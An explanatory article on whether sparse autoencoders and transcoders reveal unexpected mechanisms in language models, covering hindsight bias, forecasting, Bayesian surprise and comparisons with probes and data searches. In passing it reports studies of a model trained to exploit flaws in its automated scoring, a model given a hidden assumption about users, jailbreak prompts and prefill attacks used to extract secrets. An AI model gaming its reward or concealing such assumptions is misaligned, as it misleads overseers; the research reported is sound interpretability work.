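# Have sparse dictionaries found mechanisms in neural networks that nobody expected?

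## What sparse dictionaries are and what is claimed for them

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that an algorithm learns from the internal activity of a neural network. A weighted sum of only a few of these directions approximates any single snapshot of that activity. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have used sparse dictionaries to break language models into parts that a person can name. The algorithm receives no list of concepts to look for, and some researchers hold that this has let dictionaries expose mechanisms nobody would have guessed. Others reply that the findings mostly confirmed what people already suspected, or that simpler tools would have produced them.

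### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Part of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), consists of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number. Most neurons respond to several things with no evident connection, which researchers call polysemanticity. This makes it hard to interpret a model one number at a time. If each neuron responded to only one thing, such as Arabic script or legal citations, a researcher would only have to catalogue them.

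The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here means a property of the input that the model represents. The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any one neuron. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent extra features, with some interference when several are active together. The interference stays low if few features are active at once, and most of what a model has learned is irrelevant to, for example, a sentence about bleach. Each neuron then carries a share of many features, so it looks incoherent. If the hypothesis holds, it makes more sense to look for the directions than to study individual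 neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

The commonest way to learn the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two steps. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a value for each unit $i$ of the dictionary:

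$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each unit is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then multiplies each unit's value by that unit's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these vectors to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large number of activations:

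$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum after it penalises activity, which pushes most units to zero on any given input, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to compensate, without making the activity any sparser. Another common design has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest values, setting the rest to zero.

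Nothing in this loss refers to meaning. It rewards descriptions that are short and accurate, and it is a further assumption that such descriptions pick out the model's own features. For that reason it helps to keep two words apart. A latent is one unit of a trained dictionary, whether or not it matches any concept; a feature belongs to the model, and a latent is a guess at one. (Much of the literature, Anthropic's papers included, uses "feature" for both.)

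Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Training gives each latent a number but no label. To label one, researchers rank texts by how strongly they activate it and read the top ones. For latent 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, the top texts nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker activations occur on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. With millions of latents, researchers usually have another language model do the reading. They give it texts with high and low activations, and it proposes a label for what the high ones share. To test the label, a language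 model marks which texts contain that concept, and researchers compare the marks with the latent's actual activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that there is no agreed procedure. A label can be quite generic and still separate the strongest texts from random ones, or so narrow that it misses texts that activate the latent moderately. Templeton and colleagues also found it easier to check that the concept is present when the latent fires than to check that the latent fires whenever the concept is present. Although training needs no list of concepts, the person or model labelling a latent is likely to use familiar ones, which matters for a method that is supposed to show people what they did not expect.

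### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what an activation holds, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce a computation. It takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a few active latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the model's MLP neurons with these latents gives a "replacement model", which does roughly the same job with parts that people can label. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time, on a test set that left out the tokens that were easiest for the original to predict.

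To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which hold the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model (attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another). These changes guarantee that the outputs match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the mechanisms may still differ.

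Researchers use this patched model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the latents influenced each other and the output. The nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The value of an edge from one latent to another is the source latent's activation times the strength of its connection to the target, and the values of all the edges into a latent add up to its total input. Error nodes have no incoming edges and nobody can interpret them, so they show how much of the computation remains unexplained. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes whatever has little influence on the output, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. This still leaves hundreds of nodes, so researchers label the latents by hand and group those that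 play a similar role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model. In one simple case, the model is given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continues with "Austin". In the graph, a group of latents for Dallas feeds a group for Texas. The Texas group and a group that promotes naming a capital both feed the output "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

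The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing internal values of the original model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and switched on latents for California, the output became "Sacramento". They settled their labels and groups before measuring such effects, so they could not choose them to fit the results. However, their procedure guarantees that direct effects match the graph in all layers before the one where the intervention ends, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

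The graphs of March 2025 also do not show why attention moved information where it did, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later tried to explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Outsiders can try the method on models whose weights are public, using the software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

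### Probes, prompts and data searches

Whether a dictionary was needed for a finding depends on what else was available, and three cheaper tools come up again and again.

A probe is a simple classifier, trained on activations to detect a property that the researcher chose in advance. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful intent in user prompts to Gemma 2, an open Google model. They used about 4,000 labelled prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), and tested the probes on other data with jailbreaks absent from the training set. The probes were nearly perfect and did better than classifiers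 built from SAE latents, but the researchers had to think of harmful intent first and collect examples of it.

Prompting requires no access to the model's internals. The researcher changes the model's input and reads its output. The input can be a plain question or something less direct, such as a prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer (for instance, "My secret plan is") and lets the model continue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that prefill attacks were the state of the art for eliciting secret knowledge from models.

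A data search looks for patterns in training data, inputs or outputs, again without examining the model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm clustered the differences, and a language model summarized each cluster in a sentence. One of the undocumented changes they found was more frequent use of tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

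Nobody had to suspect tables beforehand, so a data search can find something unexpected. A probe cannot do this by itself, which makes a data search the more serious competitor to a dictionary. But a data search cannot find something that leaves no trace in the data. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model that its developers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of the methods they compared detected the assumption, because it never appeared in the model's answers.

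### The argument over discovery

Anthropic argues for what it calls bottom-up methods on the grounds that training is mostly unsupervised and may produce mechanisms that nobody anticipates. Lindsey and colleagues concede that a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis once a researcher has one. But they expect that "the hypothesis generation step will often be the most difficult", and increasingly so as models become more capable. The argument can hold even when a mechanism is unsurprising in outline, because a testable hypothesis also needs details. A researcher could find some of these, such as the layer where a computation happens, by trying every option, but many others are hard to guess.

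Another argument for sparse dictionaries is that they save time. Each wrong guess about a mechanism uses up an experiment, so the time lost depends on both how many guesses are wrong and how long each test takes. Lindsey and colleagues say that once a transcoder is trained, an experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, on prompts where the method works. They also say they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this judgment subjective and acknowledge that they neither registered their expectations in advance nor ran a blinded comparison.

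Peng and colleagues turn this into a general rule about when SAEs are worth using. SAEs have tended to do worse than simple methods on tasks where the concept is an input, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or making a chatbot more sycophantic. They argue that SAEs do well when the concept is the output, as in finding what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

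The paper gives reasons why SAEs may be better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses the reconstruction starts at a disadvantage. A model trained to follow instructions can also be made to bring up a given topic just by asking. But neither classifiers nor instructions produce a list of candidate concepts, while a dictionary provides one that is broad enough to be expressive and short enough to search. Errors also do less harm in discovery. A latent for protests that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it may still suggest that protest headlines attract readers, which a researcher can then check against the headlines without using the latent. The latest version of the paper does not rule out that SAEs will prove useful for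 known concepts too, but it describes discovery as an especially promising use.

The distinction is a good one, but the evidence for it is thinner for mechanisms than for discovery in general. Peng and colleagues drew the rule from existing results. The headline study, one of their two main successes, trained an SAE on numerical summaries of texts to learn about readers. This method beat language-model prompting and older text-analysis methods at producing hypotheses. That is a real result about finding patterns in text, but it doesn't show how a network works inside. For mechanisms, they rely on the findings of Lindsey and colleagues, and the claim that those findings were unexpected rests on that subjective judgment.

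Even sceptics accept some of this. Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research in March 2025. That December, it wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that SAEs are a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but that anyone who already knows what they want to study does better to build a dataset for it. In an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reposted, one sceptic said that finding unknown unknowns was still promising, but that this was a weaker claim than the original hope of a crisp and complete decomposition of what a model represents.

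They dispute how many finds needed a dictionary. Smith and colleagues noticed through SAE latents that their data had formatting quirks, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a classifier could have used to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without regard to their content. They think they could plausibly have found these quirks without an SAE, given more time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also saw early promise in SAEs for spotting misleading correlations and poor data, but then got similar results from simple methods. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes a pattern in which the apparent advantage of SAEs disappeared once the researchers tried hard to build a strong alternative.

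Something similar happened in the comparison of models. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that SAEs found bigger differences between the outputs of different models, at lower cost, than two methods based on a language model. Two months later Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method, and it drew level in how accurate, how frequent and how interesting its differences were. Each method still caught things the other missed. In one test only the language model noticed that a retrained model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68 on average, while the SAE was better at pinning down particular symbols and turns of phrase. (The camps overlap, incidentally. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an author of the studies by Smith, Kantamneni, Jiang and Kempf alike.)

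This last comparison bears only indirectly on mechanisms. In Kempf and colleagues' version, the SAE belonged to a third model that read the answers, so both methods were used to search data, and neither examined the internals of the models being compared. Both missed the hidden assumption about women users, the sort of thing that Kempf and colleagues think access to those internals could plausibly have revealed.

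Anyone judging a claimed discovery therefore has to ask three questions. The first is what researchers expected beforehand, judging by what they had published or seriously proposed, because surprise reported afterwards is weak evidence. The second is whether a probe, a prompt or a data search would have found the same thing. A probe that confirms the finding later does not settle this, since whoever built it already knew the answer. The third is whether the finding is true of the model. A graph of a replacement model may not match the original, a latent may be mislabelled, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even partly random dictionaries score close to fully trained ones.

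## Establishing what researchers expected before a finding

People can agree on what a study found and still disagree about whether it was unexpected, because the answer depends heavily on how specifically the finding is described. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model first identifies Texas. They cite earlier studies that had already found evidence of such two-step recall in language models, so the general result is a confirmation. But those studies had not shown which groups of latents carry out the two steps in this model, so the more specific result is new.

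### Grading a finding

Before looking at what researchers expected, it helps to write the claim down at two or three levels of detail, from the broad mechanism to the particular steps, and to treat each level as a separate claim. For the Dallas example, the claims might be that the model uses an intermediate step, that a direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it, and that certain groups of latents carry each route.

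The next step is to search for dated earlier statements of each level. A statement should count only if it was specific enough for the result to have contradicted it. "Language models look up the state and then its capital" is specific enough, but "language models do something sophisticated with facts" is not. The paper's related-work section is the natural place to start, but its authors chose what to include. Much interpretability research also appears first in blog posts and forum comments, which a search of journals would miss. A published prediction of the opposite result is better evidence of surprise than the absence of any prediction, which may only mean that nobody had considered the question.

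Researchers' own expectations also matter, and they can differ between cases within one paper. Lindsey and colleagues say they initially expected the model in their study of rhyming verse to improvise the end of each line. In another case, the model works backwards from an answer that the user suggests to a maths problem. The researchers say they began that case with "a clear guess for what the result might be", so it is a poor example of a surprise.

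These searches lead to one of three grades:

- **Confirmation:** someone had already published or seriously proposed the main claim.
- **New in detail:** people expected the outline, but not the steps or the scope.
- **New in outline:** the search turns up nobody who had proposed the main claim for that case.

An overlooked paper can always come to light, so the two "new" grades are provisional.

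A sufficiently specific claim is nearly always new, but a new detail matters much only if it changes how someone would explain or predict a model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. One latent responded to the letters "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and raised the model's predicted probability of the full stop that comes next. Probably nobody would have predicted that latent, but it mainly shows that the training data contained a lot of scientific papers.

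### Hindsight bias

People tend to judge past expectations badly once they know how things turned out. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view of the world, so that the event seems more likely in retrospect than it did beforehand.

The classic demonstration is in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Students who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Others read the same passage with an added sentence saying the British had won, and they put the chance at 57.2%. Students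 falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. Across four events and several groups of students, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for anyone assessing surprising discoveries.

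In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This resembles the task of a critic in 2026 who tries to say what interpretability researchers would have expected in 2024.

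Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale, those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those given no outcome rated it 4.28. In a literature search, a passing remark in an old paper can likewise look like a prediction to a reader who knows the result. One safeguard is to show the remark to a colleague who doesn't know the result and ask what they would predict from it.

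The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failed ones, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), was preregistered and had 431 participants in Brazil. It found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Both failed replications also examined depressive symptoms, and their null results are worded almost identically, so they may not be independent.

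There is less evidence about scientific results in particular, but it is more consistent. In a 1977 study, people read how several experiments worked. Those who also saw the results found them less surprising than those who considered the same results as hypothetical. Asking participants to explain how the opposite result could have come about reduced the bias but did not remove it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of this study, which succeeded with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

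Hindsight bias makes findings look more predictable than they were, so people should be more suspicious of critics who say that everyone already knew a result. Researchers who remember being surprised by their own result provide some evidence that it was unexpected, because hindsight bias would tend to weaken that memory. But they also have a reason to stress surprise, since a surprising result makes the method that found it look more useful, so neither side's memory can settle whether the result was expected.

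### Predictions made in advance

Lindsey and colleagues' self-assessment, published in March 2025, is a good example of the difficulty. They sort the results that surprised them into those where the high-level mechanism was unexpected and those where the general outline was not too surprising but the details would have been hard to guess. Elsewhere they describe a model that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring of its answers. They write that they were surprised to find latents for those flaws active in every conversation they tested, whatever its topic.

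They say they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. They did not preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. Their list also includes only successful cases they chose to publish, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", so it can show that surprises happen but not how often.

Preregistration would have helped, because researchers would have recorded a dated prediction, and the test that would settle it, before seeing the result. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could have written down, before drawing the graph, a 70% chance that suppressing a representation of Texas would change the answer. Nobody would then have to rely on memory to establish what that researcher expected. But the record would not cover what anyone else expected, and a team that already suspects an answer might register a low number to make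 the result look more surprising. Forecasts from outside experts deal with both problems. The experts see the model, the prompt and the method, and give probabilities for several possible mechanisms. Researchers can collect these forecasts even after publication from experts who have not heard the result, as in the 1977 study, but such experts get harder to find as a finding becomes famous.

The best-known forecast of dictionary research concerned which experiments and practical uses a paper would demonstrate. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had long complained that interpretability produced few useful tools, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which Templeton and colleagues released on 21 May. The Manifold prediction-market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list. Casper gave 99% to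 experiments in which people judge whether the inputs that activate a latent make sense, 95% to experiments that turn hand-picked latents up or down, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. He gave between 5% and 25% to the other seven, which mostly concerned practical uses and often required SAEs to beat existing methods. They included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was present in the SAE's training data (25%) and fixing a new bug that was not (5%).

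The first three happened and the other seven did not. Casper scored the paper by adding $1-p$ for each thing it did and subtracting $p$ for each thing it did not do, where $p$ was his probability:

$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

This is the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number he had expected, 3.74. It measures the paper against his expectations, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed. His forecasts did well, since everything he had given more than a 50% chance happened and nothing he had given less than 50% did.

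The prediction market was on whether at least eight of the ten would happen by 26 May 2025 for a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" after its creator presumed that fewer than eight had happened and invited objections.

These predictions are a good model of form because they are dated and include numbers, and Casper scored them in public. But they are about kinds of experiment, so they can't show whether any particular mechanism was expected. All ten could have been right even if every mechanism in the paper was a surprise, or wrong even if none was. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected to a later set of Casper's predictions because a forecast about a laboratory's "next paper" depends on how the team divides its work into papers. It is better to ask whether something will happen by a given date.

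A language model can also forecast a result if its training data ends before any paper, talk or preview made the result public. Such a model cannot have learned the result in training, and a researcher can ask it the question hundreds of times. But the person who writes the question knows the result and can easily give it away, for example by describing the true mechanism more precisely than the false ones. The alternatives need to be equally detailed, and preferably written by someone who has not seen the result.

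### Measuring how far beliefs moved

With probabilities from before and after a finding, there is a way to put a number on the surprise. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the later belief from the earlier one. For a claim that is either true or false, with probability $p$ before the evidence and $q$ after it, the surprise in bits is

$$S = q \log_2 \frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

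If a researcher thought a mechanism 10% likely and the evidence raises this to 90%, the result is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 2.85 - 0.32 \approx 2.5 \text{ bits}$$

A researcher who began at 60% and also ends at 90% gets

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.53 - 0.20 \approx 0.3 \text{ bits}$$

Both researchers now believe the same thing, but the finding surprised the first about eight times as much.

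The number is only as accurate as the earlier probability used to calculate it. Someone who began at 1% instead of 10% would get about 5.5 bits, more than twice as much. Hardly anyone can tell afterwards which of the two they would have said, so the formula gives false precision when applied to recollections. It also measures only how far a belief moved, so a mistaken finding that convinces people produces just as much surprise as a true one.

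Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, used a version of this measure to steer an automated search for scientific hypotheses. They repeatedly asked a language model, GPT-4o, whether a hypothesis was true, both before and after it saw the result of an analysis. They used the share of "true" answers to estimate its belief and how firm that belief was. They counted a result as surprising only if it moved the average belief across 50%, so a move from 60% to 90% would not count. In a human study of more than 500 hypotheses from fields such as biology and economics, 67% of the results that met this criterion also surprised experts. That is encouraging for using models as forecasters, but the other third did not surprise the experts, and none of the fields was interpretability. The method also did not need a model with an early cut-off, because it aimed to extend the model's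 own knowledge, whereas finding out what people expected at some date does require one.

The amount of surprise also depends on whose beliefs go into the formula. Newcomers to the field will find almost any mechanism surprising, and the authors are too few and too involved. The most useful group is researchers who knew the literature when the work began but took no part in it, along with any subject specialists, such as biologists for a protein model. Surprise should be calculated for each person before averaging. Suppose half of them put a mechanism at 10% and half at 90%, and the evidence brings everyone to 90%. The surprise is 2.5 bits for the first half and zero for the second, or about 1.3 on average. Averaging the beliefs first would give a move from 50% to 90%, which is about 0.5 bits, and would hide that the finding had settled a disagreement.

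### A worked case: the base64 latents

Base64 encodes any data, such as an image or a program, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Such strings are common enough on the internet that language models learn to continue them. When the Anthropic researchers trained a dictionary of 512 latents on their one-layer model in 2023, one latent responded to base64. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three did.

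One of the three latents mostly responded to letters and another mostly to digits. The two predicted much the same continuations, except that the digit latent predicted another digit far less strongly. The researchers attributed this to how text is split into tokens, because two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit.

The third latent had no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded especially to the string ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. The researchers then tried to decode the strings that activated each latent most strongly. Base64 decodes in groups of four characters, and a stretch taken from the middle of a string may start at the wrong place, so they looked for the stretches that gave the most printable characters. Only the strings for the third latent contained readable text.

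| Level of detail | Claim | Earlier evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | The model represents base64 | Anthropic had found a base64 neuron in earlier models | Confirmation |
| Middle | It represents different kinds of base64 separately | The researchers cite none | New in detail |
| Fine | One latent marks base64 that encodes readable text | The researchers cite none | New in detail |

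The researchers wrote that the distinction had surprised them, but they recorded no prediction beforehand. "New in detail" seems the fairest grade, because researchers already knew that models represent base64 and the discovery refined that knowledge. One could argue for "new in outline" if the main claim were that models can tell encoded text from other encoded data.

A model's ability to distinguish base64 that encodes plain English text from other base64 is easy to explain afterwards. Such text is normally stored in ASCII, a code in which every character's byte begins with a zero. Because of those zeros, three of the four characters in each base64 group can take only half of their usual values, so a model that recognises encoded text can make better predictions. An expert asked in 2022 whether a model would make this distinction might still have said 30%, even if the result seems obvious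 now. Moving from 30% to 90% is a surprise of only about 1.1 bits.

There is no sign that anyone had asked whether models distinguish base64 strings that encode text from other base64 strings. Bayesian surprise needs a stated hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how hard the hypothesis was to think of, and dictionaries are supposed to help with thinking of hypotheses. An ordinary survey of experts has the same problem, because its author has to think of the hypothesis first. An open-ended survey would come closer if it asked experts which distinctions they expect a model to make among base64 strings, then checked whether anyone listed encoded text.

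## Testing whether a probe, a prompt or a data search would have found it

A finding can surprise everyone even if a dictionary wasn't needed to make it. Critics often argue this by building a probe for the finding and showing that it works, and defenders reply that nobody had built one before. Both can be right, because the critics are addressing whether the dictionary was necessary and the defenders are addressing whether anyone expected the finding.

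### In principle, in practice and in fact

Even if another method could have found a result when pointed at the right place, researchers might not have pointed it there with the time and knowledge they had. Sometimes another researcher did find the result first, regardless of how likely that was.

A probe built after publication shows only that a probe could have found the result in principle. To train one, a researcher has to choose a property, collect examples with and without it, and pick a layer and a token to read from. The published finding supplies most of this. Anyone can now sort base64 strings into those that encode text and those that don't, and a probe trained on them might well distinguish them. But before 2023 nobody seems to have had a reason to sort the strings that way.

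Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer to their question. Someone may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines. The concept's familiarity therefore doesn't support the critic's objection.

Defenders of sparse dictionaries can make the opposite mistake. A language model has far more behaviours than there are people studying them, so a mechanism may have gone unnoticed only because nobody looked for it. Dated publications can show whether someone found it earlier, but researchers need an experiment to learn whether a probe, a prompt or a data search would have found it.

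### Re-deriving a finding

In such an experiment, people using a rival method start from where the dictionary team started and see how far they get.

1. Fix what the rivals may know. They get the model, the question and the literature up to the date when the dictionary study began. "How does the model choose between these two names?" is a fair question, while "Does the word 'and' matter?" gives the answer away.
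2. Give them the same budget of working hours and computing, including a share of what it cost to train the dictionary.
3. Hide the answer. Human searchers must not have heard the result, and a language model's training data must end before it became public. The examples need as much care as the question, since a dataset that varies only the crucial word is a heavy hint.
4. Record whether they find the main claim, the details or neither, and count the false claims they make along the way.

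Rival methods should also be allowed to fail on some prompts, since Lindsey and colleagues drew their published cases from the roughly one quarter of prompts where their own method worked. Requiring rivals to succeed on exactly those prompts puts them at a disadvantage. A fairer test would draw prompts at random and count the failures on both sides.

If researchers using a probe, a prompt or a data search reach a finding's main claim, the dictionary was not necessary for it. If they fail, they may have been unlucky or not very good, so it takes several independent failed attempts to make a convincing case that the dictionary was needed. In a few contests the searchers were not told the answer, but for most findings nobody seems to have run such a contest.

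### The cost of guessing

Without an experiment, the next best option is to compare roughly how much work each method would take. Lindsey and colleagues count the time lost to wrong guesses in favour of dictionaries. That time grows as the number of guesses multiplied by the time each test takes. They leave out details that a program can find by trying every option, such as the layer or token where a computation happens. A program can't try everything that a model might represent, because no complete list exists.

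Suppose the right hypothesis is guess number $G$ and each test costs $t$. The alternative is a dictionary that cost $D$ to train and that $n$ investigations share, plus the time $r$ spent reading graphs:

$$C_{\text{guess}} = G\,t \qquad\qquad C_{\text{dictionary}} = \frac{D}{n} + r + t$$

The last $t$ is the cost of testing the hypothesis that the graph suggests.

The figures below are illustrative and are given in hours of a researcher's time, with computing converted at its price. Training the dictionary is assumed to take 2,000 hours and reading 8, because a graph takes up to two hours to read and, if only a quarter of prompts work, a researcher will read about four graphs to find one that works. Each row after the first changes only the assumptions stated in it.

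| Situation | Guessing and testing | Dictionary | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses, 8 hours per test, 100 investigations share the dictionary | 80 | 36 | Dictionary |
| Only ten investigations share it | 80 | 216 | Guessing |
| The third guess is right | 24 | 36 | Guessing |
| A test takes half an hour | 5 | 28.5 | Guessing |
| A test takes half an hour, but the search needs 100 guesses | 50 | 28.5 | Dictionary |

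The two methods cost the same when

$$G = 1 + \frac{D/n + r}{t}$$

In the first row this is 4.5 guesses, and it rises to 57 if each test takes half an hour. Quick tests therefore help the guesser a lot, but only if the right answer is among the guesses. A dictionary that someone else has trained and released helps the dictionary user instead, because anyone who downloads it can leave out $D/n$.

The formula also assumes that the search continues until it finds the right hypothesis. But a researcher may stop early because a wrong hypothesis passed its test. The measured effort is then low and doesn't reflect the mistake.

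### AI agents as guessers and testers

The strongest reply to Lindsey and colleagues is that AI agents now make it easy to generate and test hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that simpler methods would probably keep contributing, especially with automated validation and AI help in generating hypotheses.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent gets 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components that earlier researchers found to be involved in the model under study, and must work out what each one does. It has no dictionary, but it can see which tokens a component attends to, translate intermediate activations into the words the model would predict from them, and replace a component's output with its output on a different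 prompt (activation patching). In each round it proposes three to five hypotheses and designs experiments to test them.

The system averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Its explanations looked competitive with those of the human experts across six tasks from published studies. Such studies have usually taken several researchers a long time, so this is good evidence that $t$ has fallen.

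It is much weaker evidence about $G$. A simpler system, which received a fixed batch of results and answered in one pass, did about as well as the agent. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude, with no experiments, what it knew about one of the six circuits. Claude listed the components by layer and number, along with their functions. Claude's prior knowledge had not been obvious from the agent's work, because the agent had not mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own wording, and still got some components wrong.

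To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply. The agent was therefore also using the evidence, but its stable accuracy at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or an ability to pick out the real data.

On another task, in which a model keeps track of which object is in which box, Claude showed no explicit recall of the published work but proposed a similar algorithm without running any experiments. This counts against the idea that mechanisms are hard to guess, unless Claude had learned the gist of the paper without being able to cite it.

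The study also shows how scoring can go wrong. A second language model, GPT-5, scored each explanation by matching it to one of the published ones, so a vague explanation could still be matched to the right one. The published explanations are not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They suggest a check that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. This check is a proof of concept and tests only whether the agent has grouped components correctly, not whether its descriptions are right.

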